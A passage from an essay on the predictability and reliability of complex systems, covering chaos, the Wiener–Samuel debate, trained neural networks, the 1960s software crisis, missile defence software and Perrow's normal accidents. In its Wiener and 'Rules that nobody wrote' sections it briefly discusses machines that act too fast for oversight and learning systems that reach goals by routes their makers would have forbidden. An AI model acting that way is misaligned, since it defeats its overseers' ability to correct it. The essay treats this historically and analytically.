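|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.7500000001 |
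| 10 | 0.75 | 0.7500001 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7501 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.514 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The reason is easier to see if we write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. After 33 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. A gap of 10⁻¹⁰ has then become about 0.86, while the whole range of x corresponds to angles between 0 and 1.57. From other starting points, the gap in x grows by more than a factor of two in some steps and less in others, but the average factor is still two.

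Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about 3.3 steps, and a forecast of 100 steps needs about 30 correct decimal places. Rounding has the same effect as a measurement error. Two programs that compute the same formula, one as 4x(1 − x) and the other as 4x − 4x², will typically give unrelated results after about 50 steps when both use the usual 16 or so digits.

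Mathematicians call such a system chaotic, but some of its behavior is still predictable. Even if we cannot forecast step 60, we know that the number always stays between 0 and 1 and that, from almost any starting point, in the long run it spends one third of its time between 0.25 and 0.75.

Many machines do the opposite and shrink small differences. If each course correction halves a missile's error, an error of one metre falls to about a millimetre after ten corrections. But even such a machine can be sensitive to small differences when it has to choose between options. A car that steers smoothly around an obstacle may pass it on the left or the right because of a tiny difference in one sensor reading. Similarly, the last digit of a sum can decide between two nearly tied tokens in a language model.

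### Wiener and Samuel

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured in Chicago on the dangers of automation. *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

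Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build. But he argued that machines work so much faster than people that a machine may have finished its task before anyone understands what it is doing, too late for criticism to make a difference. Being able to stop the machine is not enough if the operator does not know when to stop it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with healthy muscles who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

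He also discussed machines that might one day decide when to launch weapons. Their programmers could not train them on real wars and would have to use war games. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

Wiener's evidence that machines could outdo their makers was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and lost. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the moves that led to wins. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and that the programmer therefore no longer had completely effective control over it.

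The programmer was Arthur Samuel, who replied in *Science* that September. In extracts quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have were specified in advance by the programmer or follow from those by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

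Samuel and Wiener meant different things by "put in". Someone who writes down the rule x → 4x(1 − x) has in a sense put in every number that follows from it, but may have no idea what the 33rd will be. Samuel was right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but Wiener was right that its makers may still not foresee it. Samuel's own program is an example, since a programmer who could foresee its moves would not lose to it.

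Samuel's point that machines have no will also does not resolve the bottle factory example, because the factory can overproduce without one. Wiener was worried about the intentions that Samuel described as "specified in advance", because people can specify something other than what they want. But Wiener made too much of the checkers program. It had escaped Samuel's control only in the sense that it won games, and he could still read its weights and switch it off.

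Wiener's claim was thus about what happens in practice, and it depends on how fast a machine acts and how much harm it can do. For example, in August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital updated the software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth began to run old code that sent out large numbers of unintended orders. Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the other seven. The firm lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The software had learned nothing and followed its rules exactly, and the engineers could have understood it if they had had a day to study it.

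In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, because computers had done so much good. He did agree with Wiener's 1952 view that the danger came from machines that embody people's own stupidity, which is close to the moral of the bottle factory. Two decades without a disaster were little evidence against Wiener's argument, because most computers of that time did work that people could check at their leisure. Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes (2022), in *Toward Ethical AIED*, point out that machines keep getting faster while people do not, so the gap Wiener described has grown. They also note that the AI researcher Stuart Russell has returned to Wiener's warnings.

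### Trusting what nobody understands

In "Science and the Compulsive Programmer", a passage from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) described programmers as the lawgivers of universes that can be almost unlimited in complexity and that always obey their laws. He did not think that this obedience made computers easy to control. According to the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), which printed extracts from the book, he called it "problematical" to say that a computer can do only what people tell it to do, because there are many ways to "tell" a computer something.

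Weizenbaum thought that people should not leave decisions in courts, psychotherapy or battle planning to computers, partly because nobody understands large AI programs. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. A complete record of the reasons could have existed, but it would have been useless because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so the record of a three-minute move would list about 36 billion of them.

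Weizenbaum also worried that people would be unable to do without such programs. In a passage that Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes, he argued that once a computer is tightly integrated into an organisation, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole, so introducing it may be irreversible.

His student Ronni Rosenberg developed this into a thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg counts the people who design, maintain and use the computer as part of the system, and she attributes the worst difficulties to poor thinking about the original problem. Designers leave out whatever they cannot easily express in a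 program. Making the program tidier does not fix this, because a clear program may still solve the wrong problem.

Her main claim is that people who use a system they don't understand are forced to trust it. They can do the computer's work themselves, which defeats its purpose, or accept its output uncritically and so move "from reliance to unjustified trust". She adds that responsibility suffers too, quoting an earlier article in which Weizenbaum wrote that when no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it.

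This leaves out a third possibility, checking the answer, which is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes a computer a lot of work, but anybody with a calculator can multiply them to check the result. A dispatcher who could never compute the shortest route for fifty deliveries can easily see whether a proposed route misses an address. People can also learn from a system's record how far to rely on it. The argument is much stronger for decisions that nobody can check quickly, such as which patient to treat first or whether a radar echo is a missile. Weizenbaum had these kinds of decision in mind.

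### A program the size of a mind

Cherniak applied the same concerns to AI that would imitate the whole of human thought. He first estimated how big such a program would be, allowing 100,000 entries each for a person's vocabulary, general knowledge and goals. For personal memories, he assumed that people live 70 years, sleep a third of that time, learn something new every waking minute and forget nine-tenths of it. This leaves over two million memories. With 600,000 patterns for seeing, hearing and moving, the total is about three million items. Cherniak called such estimates crude and put the range at one to ten million.

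He then argued that a program like this would be hard to check for reasons other than its size. Its parts would depend on each other, so nobody could check them separately. It would branch constantly, and each independent yes-or-no branch can double the number of possible paths. With 138 such branches, there would be too many paths for his proton-speed computer to check. Perfect logic would take too long, so the program would have to use quick methods that sometimes give wrong answers, and a wrong answer would not necessarily mean there was a bug. He concluded that nobody could reasonably establish that such a program was correct and complete, and called it a "practically unknowable thing-in-itself".

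The word "practically" matters because Cherniak's main examples are problems that could be solved in principle, but only with far more time than the universe has existed. He knew that logic also has absolute limits, since Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from given premises. Cherniak's conclusion applies only to complete correctness. It does not rule out checking a single property of the program, such as whether it can send a message without a password. Airlines likewise decide whom to hire as pilots without being able to check a candidate's mind for every error.

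### Rules that nobody wrote

Samuel and Cherniak assumed that someone writes a program's rules, but Lem considered machines whose rules nobody writes. In "The Black Box", a section of *Summa Technologiae*, he discussed regulators (devices that control a process) that people use without knowing how they work inside. The familiar example is the human brain, which everybody uses and nobody can fully explain. Lem thought that people should not expect to understand a machine more intelligent than themselves, and might have to build such a machine without designing its rules. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* compares this idea with deep learning, the training of large networks such as language models.

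One can still defend Samuel's reply for such networks, because programmers choose the network's structure, the examples and the measure of error, and write the rules that set the weights from these. But his claim that a machine's intentions are those of the programmer, "specified in advance", is much weaker for them. Samuel chose the features that his checkers program could weigh, so he could read the finished weights and see, for example, how much a king counted. In a modern network, training also produces the features, which no programmer specified and which may have no names. Much of what goes into the network comes from the training examples, which for a language model are texts by millions of people who had no part in the design.

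Faults are harder to fix in a trained network than in a conventional program, where an engineer can often find the faulty line and change it. A trained network has no such line, and further training to remove one behaviour may alter others.

Wiener's problem of purpose also becomes harder, because the programmers specify a score and the training process finds a way to achieve it. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that any rule people give a machine has more than one interpretation. A machine that learns can find new ways to reach its goal, including ways its makers would have forbidden had they thought of them. They cannot simply remove this ability, because it also makes the machine useful.

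A network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and then stops, so the halting problem does not make it hard to predict. The difficulty is again the number of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The network is far smaller than that number, so there must be regularities that would let researchers skip most of the prompts, but training does not reveal what they are. Researchers do have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can read or change any weight and run the network again from exactly the same state. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, has about 235 billion weights.

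## Did the 1960s and 1970s show that complex systems must fail?

In the 1960s and 1970s, a number of engineers and critics claimed that a sufficiently complex system is bound to fail. This is a stronger claim than saying that its behaviour can't be fully predicted, because people can use a machine safely without foreseeing everything it will do. Those who made the claim seldom said whether "complex" meant having many parts, many interactions or many possible states, and the claim changed as it spread from computer programs to missile defence and then to nuclear power stations.

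### The software gap

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee held a conference at Garmisch, Germany, on "software engineering", then an unfamiliar phrase. In the conference report, Edward David of Bell Labs and Alexander Fraser of Cambridge University described a widening gap between ambitions for software and what it achieved. They were particularly alarmed by "the seemingly unavoidable fallibility of large software", because a malfunction could now kill hundreds of people in one vehicle, or even endanger nations.

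Others at Garmisch found this too gloomy. John Buxton thought it obvious that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well, and said that the conference was concerned with the rest. Kenneth Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because he thought it applied only to large systems, not to payroll programs or sorting routines. A participant named Hastings, who worked with many large installations running OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new range of computers, said that their users seemed reasonably satisfied. Brian Randell then asked whether any existing system was good enough for people's lives to depend on it from second to second. Hastings and Randell could both be right, since a system reliable enough for accounting may be far too unreliable for air traffic control.

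Several participants also doubted that size was the main cause of the trouble. Kinslow, an engineer, said he had never known an engineer to build a record-breaking bridge from untried materials to carry an entirely new sort of traffic, but that IBM had done the equivalent with OS/360. David and Fraser themselves blamed the habit of doing research, development and production in a single project. Robert McClure pointed out that users of an older IBM computer had been content for years with a limited operating system, while customers of another manufacturer complained loudly about a better one on a new computer because they had been promised far more.

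OS/360 was very large and very new, so its troubles could not show whether size or novelty was to blame. Separating the two would take evidence from large systems that resembled earlier ones, or at least from a fair sample of large systems, and the participants at Garmisch mostly had anecdotes about troubled projects. Participants at the follow-up conference near Rome in 1969 heard about some large projects that had gone well. In the conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey says that such projects "don't all fail" and that some had been astonishingly successful. The report's case histories include software for the Apollo moon programme and for an electronic telephone exchange.

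### How fast the difficulty grows

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who took part in both conferences, gave the worry a mathematical form. In *On the reliability of programs*, a lecture from the years just after Garmisch, he considered a program of N components, each of which is right with probability p. The probability P that the whole program is right then satisfies

P ≤ pᴺ.

This is the product rule applied to mistakes instead of broken parts. Unless p, the probability that each part of the program is correct, is very close to 1, a large program will almost certainly contain a mistake.

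The inequality concerns whether a program contains a mistake, not how often it fails, and a program with many mistakes can run for years without failing. It also does not specify how large p is. If programmers can make each component more dependable as programs grow, as chip makers did with transistors, P need not fall.

Dijkstra thought that complex systems could be made reliable. His example was his university's computer, which multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, and trying them all at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second would take more than 30,000 years. People trust a multiplier anyway, because they know how its circuit is built and can work out that if certain cases come out right, the others must too. He wanted programmers to write only programs that allow this kind of reasoning.

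In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra blamed the software crisis chiefly on the thousandfold growth in the power of computers, which had led society to ask for programs that programmers did not know how to write. But he rejected the suggestion that the effort of writing a program must grow with the square of its length. He said that nobody had proved this and that he could find no reason for it to be true.

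Suppose a program has 100 components. If any of them can affect any other, a programmer has 4,950 pairs to think about. If the programmer divides them into ten groups of ten, connected only through simple, well-defined interfaces, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in all. Dijkstra expected that with enough such structure, effort would grow only in proportion to length. He also predicted that well before 1980, the kind of system that then strained programmers' abilities would take only a few percent of the labour to build and be virtually free of bugs. That prediction was wrong, but his argument against the square law does not depend on it.

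The best-known square law of the period is in Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, which employed over 1,000 people at its peak and took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. He observed that if every part of a task has to be coordinated separately with every other part, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 links between them. Four workers have six links, and 1,000 workers have 499,500.

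A made-up project shows the effect on the schedule. Suppose that the programming itself takes 100 person-months and that each pair of workers spends half a person-month on coordination. The project then lasts 100/n + (n − 1)/4 months:

| Workers | Programming per worker (months) | Coordination per worker (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
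| 40 | 2.5 | 9.75 | 12.25 |

Forty workers take as long as ten. Training new workers also takes experienced workers away from the job. Brooks therefore stated his law, "oversimplifying outrageously" as he put it, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Brooks's law is about schedules and relates to failure only indirectly. Brooks thought much of debugging consisted of repairing misunderstandings between programmers, and more links between programmers mean more misunderstandings. He also found that few projects planned to spend half their schedule on testing but most did, and that many were on time until they began testing the whole system.

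Like Dijkstra, Brooks thought designers could cut the number of links. He adopted Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like surgical teams, in which one person designs and writes the program and about nine others assist. If 200 people work in 20 such teams and only the 20 chief programmers have to coordinate with one another, the number of links falls from 19,900 to 190. The square law gives the number of links when nobody takes steps to avoid them.

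### Who declared a crisis?

Histories of computing often include the software crisis of 1968. Haigh (2010), a historian of computing, checked the conference reports for his discussion draft *Crisis, What Crisis?* and found the phrase "software crisis" only once in the volume from the 1968 Garmisch conference, in a remark by the editors. The phrase spread mainly after Dijkstra's 1972 lecture. Haigh concludes that Dijkstra proclaimed a crisis in 1972 and attributed it to the 1968 conference.

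Who was invited matters more here than who coined the phrase. Another draft, *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010), reports that 28 of the 53 full participants at Garmisch had contributed to Algol, an international project to design a programming language, and that nobody in charge of a company's ordinary business programs attended. Most participants knew about operating systems and programming languages, which was mostly what "software" meant at the time. Many had also written excellent programs in small teams, so the huge industrial projects looked especially bad to them. Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, likewise calls the picture of the crisis greatly exaggerated, and adds that the organisers presented it alongside their own solutions.

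This weakens Garmisch as evidence about large programs in general, because its participants had mostly worked on the newest and hardest kind. Other programs may also have had problems. Haigh documents complaints about computer projects from the 1950s onwards, though companies usually blamed the organisation rather than the software. He also says that nothing in the broad outline of the usual story is altogether false.

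### Safeguard

Randell's question about systems on which lives depend became political in 1969. On 14 March President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars, computers and nuclear-armed interceptor missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. It would have up to twelve sites, the first two protecting Minuteman missiles in their silos. Computers would have to track the warheads, tell them from decoys and guide the interceptors, all within minutes.

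Some computer specialists organised against Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Among them was Daniel McCracken, a writer of programming textbooks who led a group called Computer Professionals Against the ABM. J. C. R. Licklider, who had directed much of the Defense Department's early funding of computer research, wrote a chapter for a book by the system's opponents. These critics argued that programmers get large systems to work by using them and correcting what goes wrong, and that nobody could do so with Safeguard because its first real use would be in a nuclear war. R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, a report of a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton, also reports that people can never adequately test missile defences because they cannot stage a trial nuclear war.

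Congress listened mainly to physicists. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), Slayton attributes this to the state of physics and computing as disciplines. Physicists could calculate results from established laws, and other physicists could check them. Outside the atmosphere, for example, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a cheap decoy can fool the radar, and better management cannot change that. Computer specialists could cite only their experience with earlier projects, and supporters of Safeguard could reply that the next project would go better. Cimbala (2014), reviewing the book, adds that neither profession was united on whether missile defence was feasible or desirable.

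Physicists also had better connections. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) lists all the former presidential science advisers and several former heads of defence research among the opponents. From March 1969 outside scientists testified before committees that had traditionally relied on the government's own experts. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on a key vote, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew saved the system by breaking the tie.

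Safeguard became fully operational at a single site in North Dakota on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to deactivate it, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976. By then the United States had spent over 30 billion dollars on it at 2010 prices. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited the site to 100 interceptors, which a large attack could easily overwhelm.

Safeguard closed for reasons other than software failure, so its closure does not prove the computer specialists right. Spinardi finds that the programme kept reasonably well to its budget and schedule, contrary to the view that huge software projects never do. Test interceptions over the Pacific also succeeded, though against only a few targets at a time. Whether the software would have worked against hundreds of warheads among decoys and nuclear explosions is still unknown, as the specialists had predicted.

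### Parnas and the Eastport group

Missile defence returned in March 1983, when President Reagan called for a system that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), set up a panel on the computing it would need. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft for years and had no general objection to defence research, resigned from the panel in June 1985 with eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software. The Association for Computing Machinery reprinted them as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

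Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If a beam bends by 2 centimetres under ten tonnes and 4 under twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure it will bend by about 3 under fifteen, because small changes in load cause small changes in bending. Programs have no such guarantee, since changing one bit of the input can send a program down a different path. Digital circuits also have an enormous number of states, but they consist largely of many copies of small units that engineers can test exhaustively. Software rarely has this repetition, because programmers who need the same thing twice reuse the same code.

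He overstated the contrast when he wrote that a system described by continuous functions can contain no hidden surprises. The rule 4x(1 − x) is continuous, but applying it about thirty times can turn an immeasurably small difference in the starting value into a large one. Engineers can usually keep beams and amplifiers in a range where this does not happen, but programmers have no simple equivalent.

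His case against SDI in particular rested less on the number of states than on the circumstances of its use:

- The programmers would not know the characteristics of the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change them on the day.
- Nobody would know which computers, sensors and communication links would survive the start of the attack.
- There could be no test under realistic conditions.
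- The war would be over too soon for anyone to correct a program during it.

The last point reflects how the military got its software to work. Parnas described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam, and programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships. He thought that software became reliable only through such corrections. Methods for surviving the loss of some equipment would not help much either, because they had worked only where failures were rare, independent and familiar from experience. An attacker would make failures common, related and unfamiliar.

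Parnas also thought that better programming methods would not be enough, and he had tried them. In 1977 the Navy asked him to rebuild the program of a military aircraft using the principles that Dijkstra and other academics recommended. People expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished after eight. Parnas reported that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built a similar system before. That is much the same as Kinslow's remark about the bridge, and is one reason Dijkstra's bug-free 1970s never arrived. The programs that Parnas had seen mathematically proved correct were all well under 500 lines. Others have since proved much longer programs correct, including an operating-system core of nearly 9,000 lines in 2009. But a proof can show only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas pointed out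 that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

Parnas wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded," but he did not conclude that the system would fail. This doubt was almost as bad as failure for a system meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete, because no government would give up its own missiles if it could not trust the defence.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported at the end of 1985 and disagreed. It accepted that software was the central problem and criticised the contractors for designing the weapons first and the software later. But it blamed the trouble on designs in which a central computer would direct the whole battle. It recommended many loosely coordinated battle groups that would each find and attack missiles largely by themselves. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile,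 but the programs would be simpler, and engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would behave.

The Eastport design applies Dijkstra's remedy of reducing interactions, but it needs extra weapons. If three groups each stop a missile with probability 0.8, independently of one another, only 0.8 percent of missiles get through. Parnas objected that the groups would not be independent, because they would need to share tracking data and would run the same software against the same decoys. A new decoy that fooled one group would probably fool all three, and then every missile would get through. Even a single group would need realistic testing, which was the difficulty he had started with. The Eastport design might have been easier to build than the contractors' designs, but the report did not explain how to make up for the lack of realistic trials.

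SDI never produced a working shield, so again nobody learned who was right about the software. In 2004 the United States began to deploy a more modest system against small attacks, with interceptors in Alaska and California. According to Cimbala, its test results were mixed even in conditions that seemed to favour the defence. He also reports Slayton's view that missile defence has become easier as a physical problem, since there are fewer missiles to stop, but harder as an information problem, because the threats are more varied and keep changing. The complexity is "arbitrary", a word Brooks had also used, meaning that it comes from human institutions and choices rather than laws that an engineer could learn once and rely on.

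Real use revealed a fault in a smaller system, the Patriot missile. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, far longer than its designers had expected. A tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, and an incoming Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. The battery searched the wrong place and did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. R&D World reports that bugs in the Patriot system led to two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war.

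### Laws for every system

Meanwhile, other writers had extended the claim from software to systems of every kind. John Gall, an American paediatrician, made the most sweeping version of it in his half-joking book *Systemantics* (1975), which offered laws that were supposed to hold for governments, hospitals and machines. Gall claimed that complex systems usually operate in failure mode, that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch never works and cannot be patched to make it work.

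If "failure mode" means that something is broken somewhere, Gall's first law follows from the product rule for any system with enough parts. If a computer is so large that a chip fails every 10 hours on average, and each replacement takes a day, at least one chip will be out of order more than 90 percent of the time. But a computer that can work around a lost chip still gives correct results, so the law is little help in predicting whether users will notice a fault.

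Gall's law about evolution is good advice, and Alan Perlis had similarly recommended at Garmisch that people develop the good, limited systems that already existed. As a law, though, it is hard to refute. The Saturn V moon rocket might seem to be a counterexample, because it worked on its first flight in 1967 although its two lower stages had never flown before. A defender of Gall could reply that it had evolved from smaller rockets, and could say the same of almost any machine, since almost all machines resemble earlier ones.

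The sociologist Charles Perrow made a much more careful attempt in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He based his argument on two properties of systems. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned or expected and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. It depends on the kind of interactions as well as their number. An assembly line can have thousands of parts, but when one station stops, everyone can see which one it is and what will happen next.

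The other property is tight coupling, meaning little slack between one event and the next. Processes cannot wait, steps have to happen in a fixed order, and equipment and people are hard to replace. A chemical reaction is tightly coupled because operators cannot postpone their response if it overheats, whereas a university is loosely coupled because a class can meet next week if the lecturer is ill.

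Perrow placed industries in a grid according to these properties:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly simple, visible interactions** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Dams, railways |
| **Many unexpected interactions** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |

Systems in the bottom right cell will sooner or later have what he called system accidents, in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

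Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in their pipes closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also reduced the emergency cooling, because another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water. About half the core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

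Each of these failures was minor, and the plant had a safeguard against most of them. Perrow also argued that organisations cannot meet the conflicting demands of such accidents. The people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise because the interactions are unexpected, but they also need to follow orders and drills exactly because the process cannot be delayed. He argued that adding safety devices may make things worse by adding interactions. He therefore recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought that people could live with aircraft and chemical plants and improve them.

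### Organisations with few accidents

Around the time Perrow's book appeared, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began to study organisations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, on aircraft carriers and at a nuclear power station in California. They found that these organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, had several people check the same thing and treated small mistakes as warnings. On a carrier's flight deck, authority followed rank in quiet periods but passed to whoever had the relevant knowledge in busy ones, and the most junior sailor could stop a landing. This looks like a way out of Perrow's dilemma, since the same people switch between the two kinds of organisation.

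These researchers chose organisations because they had good records, so the studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and still suffered disasters. The carriers had not always been safe either. A fire on the USS *Forrestal* in 1967 killed 134 men, and the Navy changed its training and equipment because of it. A carrier's crew also launches and recovers aircraft all day and learns from each small mishap, whereas a missile defence crew would have had no such practice.

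The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US nuclear arsenal as his test. The military had handled thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental detonation or war, which seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found a long list of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway before an officer stopped them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida because someone had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

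Some of the dangers came from the safeguards. In 1968 a B-52 that was circling near a missile-warning radar in Greenland crashed with four hydrogen bombs on board. One of its tasks was to confirm that the radar still existed if communications failed, so that a broken cable would not be mistaken for a Soviet attack. If it had hit the radar, the crash itself might have been mistaken for one.

Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the Berkeley school. He showed that the good record owed more to luck than people had thought. But somebody did stop the fighters, and the Berkeley school can count every near miss as a case where the safeguards held. The same event therefore fits both theories, unless one of them predicts how often near misses occur and how often they turn into disasters.

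Perrow's theory includes no such figures, and critics have said that this makes it hard to test. There is no agreed scale for interactive complexity or coupling, so an analyst who knows that an accident has occurred can easily find that the system had plenty of both. A long period without accidents does not count against the theory, because Perrow claimed only that they will happen eventually. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in 2001 that the theory does not even fit Three Mile Island very well. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had at first misread the signs in a similar way. Engineers had written warnings that never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. On this view the accident was foreseeable and happened because people did not pass on what they already knew.

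Perrow accepted that the most famous disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, were not system accidents in his sense. They had more ordinary causes, such as managers who ignored known dangers. His theory therefore covers only a few events, too few to estimate their rate reliably.

Frederick Wolf made one of the few attempts to measure complexity beforehand. In 2001 he compared American oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous material. The result fits Perrow's theory, but it also fits the product rule, because a plant with more pipes and valves has more places that can leak. Separating the two explanations would require comparing plants that have similar numbers of parts but whose parts interact in different ways.

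### What remains of the claim

The claim that complex systems must fail is either trivial or false as a law of logic. Over an unlimited time, anything with a failure rate above zero will fail, whether it is a light bulb or a nuclear power station. But it is logically possible for a large system to work for a stated time under stated conditions. The arguments that count parts, pairs of programmers or possible states all depend on the assumption that quality and structure stay the same as size increases. Integrated circuits broke that assumption for parts, and Dijkstra and Brooks explained how programmers could break it for interactions.

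The claim is more defensible as a statistical tendency. If everything else stays equal, more essential parts mean more random failures, and more interactions create more places where design faults can go unnoticed. But other things change over time. The rate of fatal accidents per flight on large airliners has fallen by well over 90% since the 1960s, although the aircraft have gained millions of lines of software and Perrow had put them in his most dangerous category. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study the crashes and many of the near misses, so designers keep learning what they failed to foresee. Designers of nuclear power stations have far fewer years of operation to learn from, and designers of missile defences against a large attack have none.

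The warning about systems that nobody has tried in real conditions has therefore held up best. Speakers at Garmisch raised it when they complained that they were being asked to build bridges of a kind never seen before, and Parnas and the opponents of Safeguard later made it precise. The evidence of the period supports it quite well, since people came to trust systems such as telephone exchanges and airliners mostly after those systems had been used and corrected. Parnas could also rely on software in military aircraft and reject it for SDI without contradicting himself. Both had far more states than anyone could check, but only the aircraft software could be tried in real conditions.

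The warning does not imply that an untried system will fail. In July 1969, while the Senate was debating Safeguard, the computer in Apollo 11's lunar module became overloaded during the first Moon landing and signalled a series of alarms. Its designers had programmed it to drop less important work when overloaded, and the landing succeeded. NASA had flown an earlier module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months before, and had rehearsed the rest of the landing in simulators, where flight controllers had mishandled a similar alarm a few weeks earlier. Safeguard's engineers could rehearse parts of their system too, but an enemy would have tried to deceive its computers by designing the real attack to differ from the rehearsals.

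## How much reliability can testing establish?

Telephone exchanges and airliners won people's trust mostly through use, which leaves open how much use is enough. Missile engineers faced this question early. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, a 1954 paper, argued that no laboratory test can reproduce the mixture of stresses on a missile in flight, and that the share of successful test flights is a better guide to reliability.

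If each flight fails with probability q, independently of the others, n flights in a row succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A missile that fails one flight in seven would still succeed twenty times in a row nearly 5 percent of the time. Ruling out such a missile with more confidence takes more flights, and the number needed becomes impractically large for machines that must hardly ever fail.

### The failure-free test

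For a machine that runs continuously, hours take the place of flights. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). Suppose that engineers want to rule out any failure rate of λ or more. A machine that bad would get through the test with a probability of at most exp(−λT), so they choose T to make this 1 percent:

exp(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ.

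If a machine runs for about 4.6/λ hours without failing, testers can say with 99 percent confidence that its failure rate is below λ. For 95 percent confidence, the test takes about 3/λ hours.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Test with one copy | Test with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6 months | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 53 years | 6 months |
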